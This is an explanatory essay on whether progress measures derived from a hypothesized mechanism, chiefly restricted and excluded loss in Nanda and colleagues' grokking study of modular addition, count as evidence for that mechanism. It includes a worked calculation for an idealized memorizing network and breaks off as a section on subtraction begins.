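# Progress measures derived from a hypothesized mechanism as evidence for that mechanism

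## What is a progress measure, and why would it be evidence about a mechanism?

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute repeatedly during a neural network's training, and that changes more smoothly than the network's test performance and usually earlier. Some progress measures are derived from a hypothesis about the network's mechanism, meaning the algorithm the network carries out and the parts of the network that carry out each step. A researcher with such a hypothesis about a trained network can work out a quantity that should track the mechanism, then go back through the training run to see how that quantity changed. If it changed as expected, how strongly this supports the hypothesis depends mostly on what else could have produced the same curve.

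### Modular addition and grokking

The standard test case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. For example, 9 + 7 modulo 12 is 4, because the sum is 16 and we subtract the full turn of 12. For another modulus P, the numbers run from 0 to P−1 and we subtract multiples of P. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on this task with P = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They used 30% of these, about 3,800, for training and kept the rest for testing.

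The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The task therefore amounts to filling in the blank cells of a table, and *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares it to solving a Sudoku. For each question the network outputs 113 logits, one raw score per possible answer. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is low when most of the probability is on the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7 (the natural logarithm of 113), and one that puts all of it on the right answer has a loss of 0. Training loss is the average over the training questions, and test loss is the average over questions the network has never seen.

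Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each meant to lower the training loss a little. Along the way, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They can later run any measurement on the network as it was at a given checkpoint, including measurements nobody had thought of during training.

A network can reach a low training loss without learning to add. A memorizing network does this by storing the training answers, and it has no rule for anything else. Power and colleagues found that some networks memorize first and generalize much later, which they called grokking. In their best-known example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 was close to perfect on the training questions within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen questions barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million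 steps to reach the same level. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues behaved similarly on a shorter scale. It fitted its training questions early, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

For most of such a run, the accuracy and loss curves are nearly flat. Either the network is making little progress, drifting until it happens upon a rule that works, or the rule is forming during the plateau in a way that these curves don't reflect. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires measuring something else.

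### Waves on a clock

For modular addition, the "something else" turned out to involve waves. A wave on the numbers 0 to P−1 is a function such as $\cos(2\pi kx/P)$. The whole number $k$ is its frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes while $x$ goes once around the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the wave with $k = 1$ is highest at 0 and lowest at 6, and the one with $k = 2$ is highest at both 0 and 6. Each frequency also has a sine wave, which is the cosine wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

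Any function on the numbers 0 to P−1 is a sum of such waves, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the sum contains. For P = 113, the sum consists of a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. These 113 amounts determine the function's 113 values exactly. The logits depend on two inputs, a and b, so splitting them up takes products of a wave in a with a wave in b, but the same principle applies. A function with the right kind of regularity may need only a few frequencies, whereas a table of arbitrary entries typically contains some of every wave.

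Modular addition has that kind of regularity, because a full turn doesn't change where a rotation ends, just as adding a multiple of P doesn't change a sum modulo P. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is a rotation of 270° and 7 is a rotation of 210°. Together they make 480°, which is the same position as 120°, or 4 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network does a version of this at several frequencies at once. It turns a and b into rotations, combines the rotations with trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer a logit that is largest when the candidate matches the combined rotation. This hypothesized mechanism is called the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The main network in their study relied on five frequencies, called its key frequencies.

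One way to check such a claim is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component of the computation to see what depends on it. The component can be a neuron or, as here, a frequency. When Nanda and colleagues set the contribution of any one key frequency in the logits to zero, the loss rose significantly, but removing any other frequency did not raise the loss.

### The first progress measures: sparse parity

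Nanda and colleagues took the notion of a progress measure from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a different task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of k of them. The learner has to discover which k bits matter. With 50 bits of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 candidate sets. A guess with two of the three bits right gets no partial credit, because its correlation with the label is exactly zero, the same as for a guess with none right.

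Networks learn the task anyway, usually after a long plateau and a sudden drop in error. This looks a lot like random search, but some of the evidence against random search can be gathered without looking inside the network. A random search is more likely to finish at the very start than at any later moment, yet across a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no run finish much earlier than usual. The time to success also depended heavily on the network's starting weights and much less on which random examples it was then trained on.

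Their positive account starts with the first training update. It considers a single neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with every weight starting at 1. The push on weight $i$ is proportional to the average of the label $y$ times the bit $x_i$, counting only the inputs for which the neuron is on. Since $y$ is the product of the relevant bits, and any bit times itself is 1, multiplying by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if it is relevant and adds it if it is not. The push is therefore proportional to the correlation between whether the neuron is on and a product of k−1 bits for a relevant weight, or k+1 bits for an irrelevant one.

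These correlations are Fourier coefficients too. For functions of ±1 bits, products of bits do the job that waves do for functions on a clock. Barak and colleagues say that a function $f$ has a Fourier gap of size $\gamma$ at the relevant set $S$ if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ made by deleting one member of $S$ and every set $S^+$ made by adding one outsider, where $\hat f$ is the Fourier coefficient. In a tiny case with five bits, two of them relevant, the two relevant weights get a push of size 3/16 and the other three get 1/16. For larger problems with even k, the gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, but it is still there, and on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples (up to logarithmic factors) are enough to pick it out from the noise. Labels that give no credit for a partly correct guess still yield a gradient that favours the right bits.

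Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with a particular kind of ±1 starting weights learns the task, given batches of examples so large that the right bits already stand out after one step. They proved something closer to the hidden-progress picture for a simplified architecture that multiplies k linear functions together. Under an idealized, continuous form of training, the relevant weights keep growing while the error stays above 49% for nearly all of the time before success. They observed the Fourier gap itself growing during training in a single neuron with a sine-wave response, but they note that their theory does not account for this growth. Summaries often overstate these results by saying that Barak and colleagues proved that training amplifies the hidden signal.

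They define a progress measure very loosely, as any function of the state of training that helps predict the time left until success. Many trivial functions meet this definition. For example, if an algorithm tries every candidate set in a fixed order, the number of steps taken so far is a progress measure. They therefore say explicitly that they do not present their measures as further evidence that training works through Fourier gaps. They use the measures to refute the idea that training is a memoryless random search, and to explore how one might quantify progress while loss and accuracy stay flat.

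### From theory to measure, or from finished network to measure

Barak and colleagues analysed what gradient descent does to the weights at the start of training, which suggested measures such as how far the most-changed weight has moved from its starting value. In principle, one could define such a measure before training any network. Nanda and colleagues instead reverse-engineered a trained network and built measures from what they found. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this second approach as the typical procedure, in which researchers derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then evaluate it on earlier checkpoints.

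The backward route does not need a theory of training, which hardly exists for most networks. But nobody knows which frequencies to track until the network has converged on them, so researchers use the finished network to help choose the measure that will later serve as evidence about it. At a minimum, a good value at the end of the curve should count for little as evidence of the mechanism.

### Why look at training at all?

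Even if we only want to know how a finished network works, its training history may be useful, because the question is hard to settle from the finished network alone.

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a system's mapping from inputs to outputs is insufficient evidence about its mechanism, because completely different mechanisms can produce the same performance. On their account, a mechanistic explanation has to identify the system's parts, their causal interactions and their organization, which researchers discover by intervening on the parts. Ablation is one such intervention.

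Interventions may not single out one explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search for explanations of networks that compute simple Boolean functions and are small enough for every candidate to be checked. In every case, more than one explanation passed. Several circuits (subsets of the network's parts) could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed tests of causal alignment with the same network. These are tiny networks on tiny tasks, and the result does not show that the Fourier account of modular addition has equally well-supported rivals. It does show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that would.

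Training history could also help decide between competing explanations, since two mechanisms that look alike at the end of training might have had to develop differently. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list distinguishing such explanations among the uses of checkpoints, and they cite the researcher Naomi Saphra's argument that analysing only the final checkpoint risks getting a structure's function or origin wrong. But they also warn that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective, because researchers already knew how the run had ended when they chose what to measure.

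### The inference, and the two things it might support

Spelled out for modular addition, the argument from a progress measure goes like this:

1. Hypothesize that the finished network adds by combining rotations at its key frequencies.
2. Derive a quantity that should depend on this mechanism. Restricted loss, for example, is the loss when one keeps only the key-frequency components of the logits, and excluded loss is the loss on training data when one removes them.
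3. Work out what curve the quantity should follow over the course of training.
4. Compute it at each checkpoint and compare the observed curve with the expected one.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The hypothesis describes the finished network, so by itself it only constrains where the curve ends. Predicting the rest of the curve requires an extra assumption about how training produces the mechanism, such as that it forms gradually while the network still relies on memorized answers. A match then supports the hypothesis and the assumption jointly, and a mismatch could mean that either one is wrong.

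Two claims that people draw from the same curve should therefore be kept separate: that the network contains the mechanism, and that it acquired the mechanism gradually. A network might contain exactly the rotation mechanism but have learned it in a few hundred steps. Restricted loss would then drop abruptly, which would not count against the hypothesis about the finished network. Conversely, suppose the network uses the key frequencies but combines them by some method other than the trigonometric identities. Restricted loss might still decline smoothly, because it measures whether the key-frequency part of the logits gives good answers, whatever computation produced it. The smooth curve would be good evidence that something built on those frequencies grew gradually, but no evidence about which of the two methods the network used. Acquisition can also be more complicated than one structure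 growing in place. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that implement an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists.

Nanda and colleagues mostly used their progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, to study how the network reached its solution. They had already argued for the Fourier multiplication algorithm with four lines of evidence, all from the trained network. Their conclusion that grokking comes from gradual amplification takes that mechanism as established. Using the measures' curves as evidence for the mechanism requires a rival hypothesis under which those curves would have been less likely. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

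## How are restricted and excluded loss built, and what did they show?

Nanda and colleagues computed restricted and excluded loss by repeating, at every checkpoint, tests they had run on the finished network. The meaning of the curves therefore depends on what the finished network does and on how good the evidence for that is.

### The network and its training

The main experiment uses a one-layer transformer that reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. A lookup table, called an embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons then processes that information, and a final linear map turns the neurons' outputs into the 113 logits.

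Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training questions) with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Every update used all the training questions, so an epoch is one update. They set weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero, to 1. At their learning rate of 0.001, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per update. A weight that did nothing to lower the training loss would lose half its size in about 700 epochs, so stored answers last for thousands of epochs only if training to lower the loss keeps offsetting the decay.

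The experiment takes little compute to repeat. *Grokking on modular addition*, a page of training runs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a full 40,000-epoch run takes about 21 minutes on one graphics card.

### Adding with waves

Write $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, so that multiplying a number by $w_k$ turns it into an angle. For each frequency $k$ that the network uses, the Fourier multiplication algorithm goes like this:

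1. The embedding supplies $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into waves in the sum. If $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\alpha + \beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$, the identities are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

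3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output map computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The output map also adds up the results for all the frequencies in use, and the total is the logit for $c$.

Step 1 is easy because a lookup table can hold any function of a single number. Step 3 is also easy, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ don't depend on the question. The network can store them as fixed weights, so it only has to multiply by constants and add. Step 2 is difficult because the network has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. An attention head can do this roughly, because it multiplies an input-dependent weight by input-dependent content. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that approximately compute such products, at one frequency each. The other two heads mostly amplify the key frequencies,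 perhaps because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, but at a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, for example, a candidate that is off by 8 TAKES the value 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full cycle of the wave. The right answer is ahead by less than 0.002. To be confident on such a small margin, the network would need enormous weights, which weight decay penalizes.

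At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. A candidate that is off by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, so lowering its total takes a third frequency, such as 52, where it scores −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56). With equal weight on the main network's five frequencies, the right answer scores 5, the candidate off by 8 scores about 1.4, and the one off by 16 scores about 2.6.

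### The evidence from the finished network

The embedding has noticeable weight at only 6 of the 56 frequencies, and the rest of the network significantly uses 5 of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Individual parts of the network are periodic at these same frequencies, such as one attention head at frequency 35 and one neuron at frequency 42.

Ten directions, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, reproduce the map from neurons to logits even more closely, with an error under 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues read off the neurons' combined output along each direction and found that a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance, as step 2 requires. At frequency 14, the coefficients on $\cos\cos$ and $\sin\sin$ were 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values the identity requires. This is the most direct evidence for the trigonometric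 identities, rather than just for the presence of waves.

A weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, with one fitted coefficient for each of the five key frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits. The fit was looser for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic function of the waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

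The ablations check whether the network depends on these parts.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only key-frequency components of the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
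| Remove the ten key directions, keep everything else | 5.27 |

Several of these simplifications lowered the loss, which makes sense if the discarded parts are left over from memorization. Removing the ten key directions raises the loss above 4.7, the loss from guessing uniformly, so the network has no other working way to compute the answer. I think this is strong evidence that the finished network computes with these five frequencies. It is somewhat weaker evidence about how the neurons form the products in step 2, because the formulas for individual neurons are approximate and don't cover 79 of the neurons.

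### From ablations to progress measures

For each candidate answer $c$, the logits form a table with one entry for every pair (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends on a and one that depends on b. Each factor is either a constant or one of 112 waves, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 products, the same as the number of entries in the table.

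At a given frequency, only four products matter for addition: $\cos\cos$, $\sin\sin$, $\sin\cos$ and $\cos\sin$. These are the ones that appear on the right-hand sides in step 2. Five key frequencies therefore give 20 terms, and the logits split into three parts:

$$L_c(a,b) = \text{constant}_c + K_c(a,b) + R_c(a,b)$$

where $K$ contains the key-frequency terms and $R$ everything else.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting $R$. It is low when the key-frequency part gives good answers without help from the rest of the logits.
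- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions after deleting $K$. It is low when the network can answer those questions without the key frequencies, so an increase counts as progress.

Excluded loss would be of little use on test questions, because a network that has only memorized answers them badly with or without the key frequencies, so the loss would start high and stay high. On the training questions, memorized answers can keep the loss low for as long as the network relies on them. Nanda and colleagues expected these answers to be spread across many of the 12,769 products, so deleting a handful should barely affect them. Once the network depends on the rotation mechanism for its training answers, the same deletion should raise the loss substantially.

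Excluded loss also depends on the network's outputs on unseen questions. The transform needs the logits for every pair, so those outputs help determine what gets deleted, though the correct answers to those questions play no part. Restricted loss keeps the four products at a frequency, and these can form waves in the difference a − b as well as the sum, so the surviving logits needn't depend on the sum alone.

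A bigger concern is that the list of key frequencies comes from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues read it off the network's map from neurons to logits, then applied it to every earlier checkpoint. In a footnote, they describe a variant that avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This variant doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so it can be computed during training. It still assumes that Fourier frequencies are the right things to delete. They describe the resulting plots as broadly similar but leave them out of the paper. Including them would have been useful, because this variant is much less open to the charge of fitting the measure to the outcome.

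They also tracked two simpler quantities. The first is the Gini coefficient of the sizes of the Fourier components, in both the embedding and the map from neurons to logits. It is 0 when all the components are the same size and close to 1 when a few make up nearly all of the total, so it measures how far the weights have concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which. The second is the sum of squared weights, which measures the overall size of the weights and doesn't involve Fourier components.

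### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, which they called memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. (The circuit in question is the rotation mechanism.)

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
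| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |

During memorization, deleting the key frequencies makes little difference because the network doesn't yet rely on them. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses hardly change, but the network's answers on the training data depend more and more on the key frequencies. Deleting one key frequency at a time showed the same pattern. The coefficients of the five terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ in the logits also grew during training.

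Performance on test questions improves suddenly during cleanup, when the network already has a working version of the mechanism. They argue that memorized material holds the network back before then by adding noise to the logits on unseen questions. In support of this, they found that keeping only the key frequencies raised the network's accuracy during training, so the network could in effect generalize before its unmodified outputs showed it.

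According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay leads training to replace memorized answers with the rotation mechanism, even though both fit the training questions. At the same training loss, the rotation mechanism needs smaller weights than memorizing some 3,800 answers, so the sum of squared weights can shrink as the network relies more on the mechanism. That sum did fall, which fits this explanation. They add, more speculatively, that memorizing needs larger weights as the number of training questions grows, while the rotation mechanism does not, so beyond some number of questions memorizing must need the larger weights of the two. Their results with different amounts of data agree with this. With 10% or 20% of the pairs the network never generalized within 40,000 epochs, with 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized at once.

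I think the paper overstates how early the circuit forms when it describes it as formed well before grokking. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup and has an inflection point just when test loss begins to drop. The mechanism seems to be usable early and still improving while the memorized answers disappear. The evidence for gradual growth before grokking comes more from excluded loss, which rises mostly during the plateau.

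### Other networks

The main run was one of five that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each of the other four networks learned its own three or four key frequencies (one used 40, 44 and 53). In all four, removing the key frequencies from the trained network raised the loss to 6.5 or more, and removing everything else lowered it. As in the main run, restricted loss began to fall before test loss did, and the Gini coefficient rose slowly and then fast. Nanda and colleagues show no excluded loss curves for these four runs, although the argument depends more on that measure.

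Two-layer transformers trained less cleanly than one-layer ones. Their runs had slingshots, which are sudden instabilities that sometimes occur with optimizers of this kind, and some reached much worse test losses. The fitted cosines explained between 84% and 92% of the variance in their logits. Nanda and colleagues plotted excluded loss for one two-layer run, and it rose fairly smoothly before grokking.

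Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They trained three networks at a dropout rate of 0.2 and three at 0.5, and all six grokked. The Fourier account fits these networks less well. Their embeddings are not concentrated on a few frequencies, they use five to nine key frequencies each, and at the 0.2 rate the cosines explain only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks needed more training and that dropout encourages redundancy. That may be right, but they computed no progress-measure curves for the dropout networks, so we don't know whether the three phases appear in them.

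The fit also varies among networks trained with weight decay. In the one trained on 80% of the pairs, two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, although its test loss was tiny. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every network that generalized under weight decay implements "some variation" of the algorithm, a phrase broad enough to include networks that the key frequencies only partly explain.

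Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, repeated the setup with networks in which most weights could take only two or three values. These networks also grokked, and a few key frequencies stood out in their embeddings and logits, though with more noise. Li did not claim to know which algorithm they had learned, because other researchers had already found networks that combine the same kind of waves differently. Li compared finished networks and loss curves, so the results support the Fourier structure but do not test the progress measures.

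### Training without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues trained the same one-layer network without weight decay to test whether excluded loss rises in any network trained for long enough. If it did, its rise in the main run would mean very little. The network without weight decay memorized the training questions but never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise. The researchers took this as a sign that the circuit for the general rule hadn't formed at all.

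This is the most useful comparison in the paper for interpreting the curves. Two runs with the same architecture, task and ability to fit the training questions differed in excluded loss and, in the same way, in generalization. Li likewise found no grokking without weight decay in the binary and ternary networks.

But the control has weaknesses. The plot shows a single run, which Nanda and colleagues chose as typical. They don't explain which frequencies they deleted, and a network that never generalizes has no obvious key frequencies to delete. If they deleted frequencies this network didn't use, a flat curve would be unsurprising even if some other frequency had started to matter. The variant in the footnote would settle this, because it checks all 56 frequencies. Turning off weight decay also changes the whole course of training, so the control shows that excluded loss and generalization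 go together, but not that the growth of the circuit causes the generalization.

Grokking does not require weight decay specifically, since dropout also produced it. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights ($\ell_1$ regularization) did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths Nanda and colleagues tried. They guess that this penalty favours using few neurons, whereas the rotation mechanism needs to spread its computation over many.

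### The random-walk view of grokking

Nanda and colleagues used their curves to argue against one explanation of grokking, which Millidge (2022) presented as speculative intuition in *Grokking Grokking*. On this account, a large network can fit its training data perfectly with many different settings of its weights, and if the network is large enough, these settings form one connected region. Training enters the region at a more or less random point, most likely one that generalizes badly. Because the training loss is the same throughout the region, the weights then drift through it, driven by the noise that comes from computing each update on a random sample of the data. Grokking happens when they reach a part of the region that generalizes. Weight decay would speed this up by shrinking the region.

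If the network were on a random walk, nothing about it would need to improve during the plateau. The walk could drift towards the solution by chance, but there is no reason for dependence on five particular frequencies to build up steadily over 8,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network did not find its solution by chance, and I think the curves justify this. Their training setup also supports the conclusion, though they don't make this argument. Every update used the full training set, so the network grokked without the sampling noise that is supposed to drive the walk.

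Millidge revised this view in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), acknowledging that the original post had not explained why the wandering should lead towards generalization, given that networks grok reliably and rarely lose the ability afterwards. He proposes that sampling noise pushes the weights, on average, towards flatter regions of the loss surface, and that these generalize better. He also suggests that flat regions take up far more of the space, so even an unbiased walk would usually end up in one. Excluded loss is much weaker evidence against this version, because a steady drift could produce smooth progress curves. But the main run had no sampling noise, which remains a problem for the revised version. The random-walk picture still has defenders. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024), for example, models grokking as Brownian motion and applies ideas from thermodynamics.

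More recent theory suggests that weights can drift without noise. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, studied an idealized, continuous form of training with a small amount of weight decay λ. They proved that the weights first move quickly to a set of solutions, as they would without weight decay, and then drift slowly along that set towards a smaller norm (overall size), on a timescale of order 1/λ. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, describes learning after memorization in much the same way, and proves the result in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay.

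This account fits the main run well. The squared weights fall throughout circuit formation, and with λ at zero the slow phase would never begin, which matches the control. The match is not exact because Boursier and colleagues assume that training without weight decay converges. It doesn't converge with the loss used for modular addition, because the network can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits. Still, if something like this account is right, the smooth curves reflect a steady pressure on the weights, and the random-walk explanation of the plateau was wrong.

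The curves don't show where the circuit came from. Nanda and colleagues lean towards a version of the lottery-ticket hypothesis, in which the random starting weights already contain faint pieces of useful circuits that training strengthens. In the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier online write-up of the project, Nanda conceded that this is hard to distinguish from training finding the circuit by luck within the first 200 steps or so. His favourite evidence was a visualization by the researcher Eric Michaud. At the end of training, the embedding's two main directions arrange the numbers in a circle, and the starting embedding already looks roughly circular when viewed along those same directions. This is suggestive, but some resemblance is to be expected because the directions were chosen using the final network. Progress measures don't help much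 here, because the first 200 steps are well inside the memorization phase, before excluded loss begins to rise.

### When will the network grok?

Someone watching these measures during the plateau would have reason to expect generalization eventually, but Nanda and colleagues could not say when. They write that they lack a general notion of the threshold at which the transition occurs. The measures therefore fall short of the definition used by Barak and colleagues, which requires a progress measure to help predict the time left until success. They help somewhat because they move earlier than test loss, but Nanda and colleagues did not try to estimate the remaining epochs from a given value of excluded loss.

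In all five main runs, memorization was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the circuit formation and cleanup that followed varied across seeds.

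## Which parts of the curves could have come out differently?

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, which largely determined where both curves would end. At the last checkpoint, the two measures amount to ablations of the kind the researchers had already run. The final values are evidence about the finished network, but they shouldn't be counted a second time because they also appear on the curves.

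The starting values were nearly fixed too. An untrained network gives all 113 answers roughly equal logits, so its loss is about 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing, whichever frequencies one keeps or deletes. Restricted loss had to fall from there to almost zero at some point, and excluded loss had to rise again once memorization had lowered it.

The path of the curves and its timing could still have come out differently. Restricted loss could have stayed at chance until test loss dropped, or excluded loss could have stayed near zero for the whole plateau and then jumped. Either result would have counted against the claim that the circuit forms gradually. But a network that only memorizes can produce some of the pattern seen in restricted loss.

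### Restricted loss in a memorizing network

The following calculation, which does not come from the papers cited, uses an idealized memorizing network for P = 113. On the 30% of pairs in its training set, the network gives the right answer a logit of M, and all its other logits are 0. It therefore guesses uniformly on unseen pairs, with a loss of 4.73. Suppose also that the training set contains exactly 30% of the pairs belonging to each answer.

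A wave in a + b has the same value for all pairs with the same sum. Keeping only such waves, at every frequency, therefore replaces each logit with its average over the 113 pairs that share a sum. For the right answer, 30% of those pairs have a logit of M, so the average is 0.3M. For a wrong answer, the average is 0. The averaged table for a candidate $c$ is thus a spike of height 0.3M where $a+b$ equals $c$ modulo 113, and a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts:

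$$\text{spike}_c(a,b) = 0.3M\left(\frac{1}{113} + \frac{2}{113}\sum_{k=1}^{56}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))\right)$$

The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the loss. If we keep only a set $K$ of frequencies, the restricted logits are

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times M}{113}\sum_{k\in K}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the output formula of the Fourier multiplication algorithm, with equal weight on each frequency. The network itself computes nothing of the kind. The formula appears because the stored answers are correct, so they follow the rule for addition, and averaging over pairs with equal sums extends that rule to the unseen pairs. (The real measure also keeps waves in a − b. These add a little noise here, which the calculation ignores.)

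With M = 18.5, the training loss is about 10⁻⁶. Keeping only the main network's five key frequencies gives the right answer a logit of 0.49 and the best wrong answer a logit of 0.25, so the restricted loss is about 4.25. Keeping all 56 frequencies puts the right answer ahead by 5.55 on every question, including the 70% left out of training, and the loss is about 0.36.

| Logit M on stored answers | Training loss | Restricted loss, 5 frequencies | Restricted loss, 56 frequencies | Excluded loss, 5 frequencies |
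|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.47 | 1.88 | 0.007 |
| 18.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.25 | 0.36 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.96 | 0.014 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Restricted loss falls as M grows, while test loss stays at 4.73. So restricted loss can start to fall before test loss just because the logits are getting larger, and an early fall is not by itself evidence of a mechanism.

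The size of the drop is more informative. At a training loss of 10⁻⁶, memorization accounts for a drop of about 0.5 in the five-frequency version. A memorizing network would reach the main network's final restricted loss only if M were well over 1,000. Real memorizing networks, unlike this one, also give large and erratic logits to unseen questions, so the calculation is only a rough estimate of how much of the drop memorization alone could explain.

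Restricted accuracy is a weaker test than restricted loss. Each cosine in the formula reaches its maximum only at the right answer, so in the idealized network the right answer scores highest for any choice of frequencies, which makes restricted accuracy 100%. (With an ordinary random split, some answers would have more training pairs than others, and the network would get a few questions wrong.) The higher accuracy that Nanda and colleagues found under restriction is weak evidence of early generalization, because a table of stored answers would pass the same test.

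The main run contains evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In the idealized network, lowering restricted loss from 4.25 to 3.96 requires the training loss to fall by five orders of magnitude. In the real run, restricted loss began to fall during circuit formation, while the training loss was flat and the squared weights were shrinking. Growing logits are therefore a poor explanation for that fall, although they could explain a small drop during memorization.

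### What excluded loss rules out

Excluded loss behaves very differently in the memorizing network, where it stays near zero. Deleting the five key frequencies reduces a stored answer's logit lead from M to about 0.97M, which at M = 18.5 raises the loss only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Even deleting all 56 frequencies leaves a lead of 0.7M, or about 13, and a loss below 0.0003. Larger logits reduce excluded loss further.

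Neither memorization nor growing logits would make excluded loss rise while the training loss stays flat. That happens only if the key frequencies replace the rest of the logits as the source of the model's correct answers on the training data. Excluded loss is clearly the better test of the two measures, because this could easily have failed to happen. In the run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise.

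The exact timing of the excluded loss curve is less trustworthy than its direction. Suppose the right answer always leads by 18.5 on the training questions, and this lead gradually moves from stored answers to the key frequencies. If a lead of $m$ remains after the deletion, excluded loss is about

$$\ln(1 + 112e^{-m})$$

When half the lead has moved, $m$ is 9.25 and excluded loss is only 0.01. Excluded loss reaches 0.1 when about 62% of the lead has moved and 0.7 when about 75% has. A steady changeover would look like a long flat stretch followed by a late rise on a linear axis, but like a steady climb from the beginning on a logarithmic axis. The epoch at which the curve visibly starts to rise is therefore a poor estimate of when the circuit started to form, and the shape of the rise depends partly on the loss formula.

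### Subtraction

Choosing frequencies from the finished network makes a good final restricted loss likely but doesn't guarantee it. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97, with 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1, much as in the original experiment.

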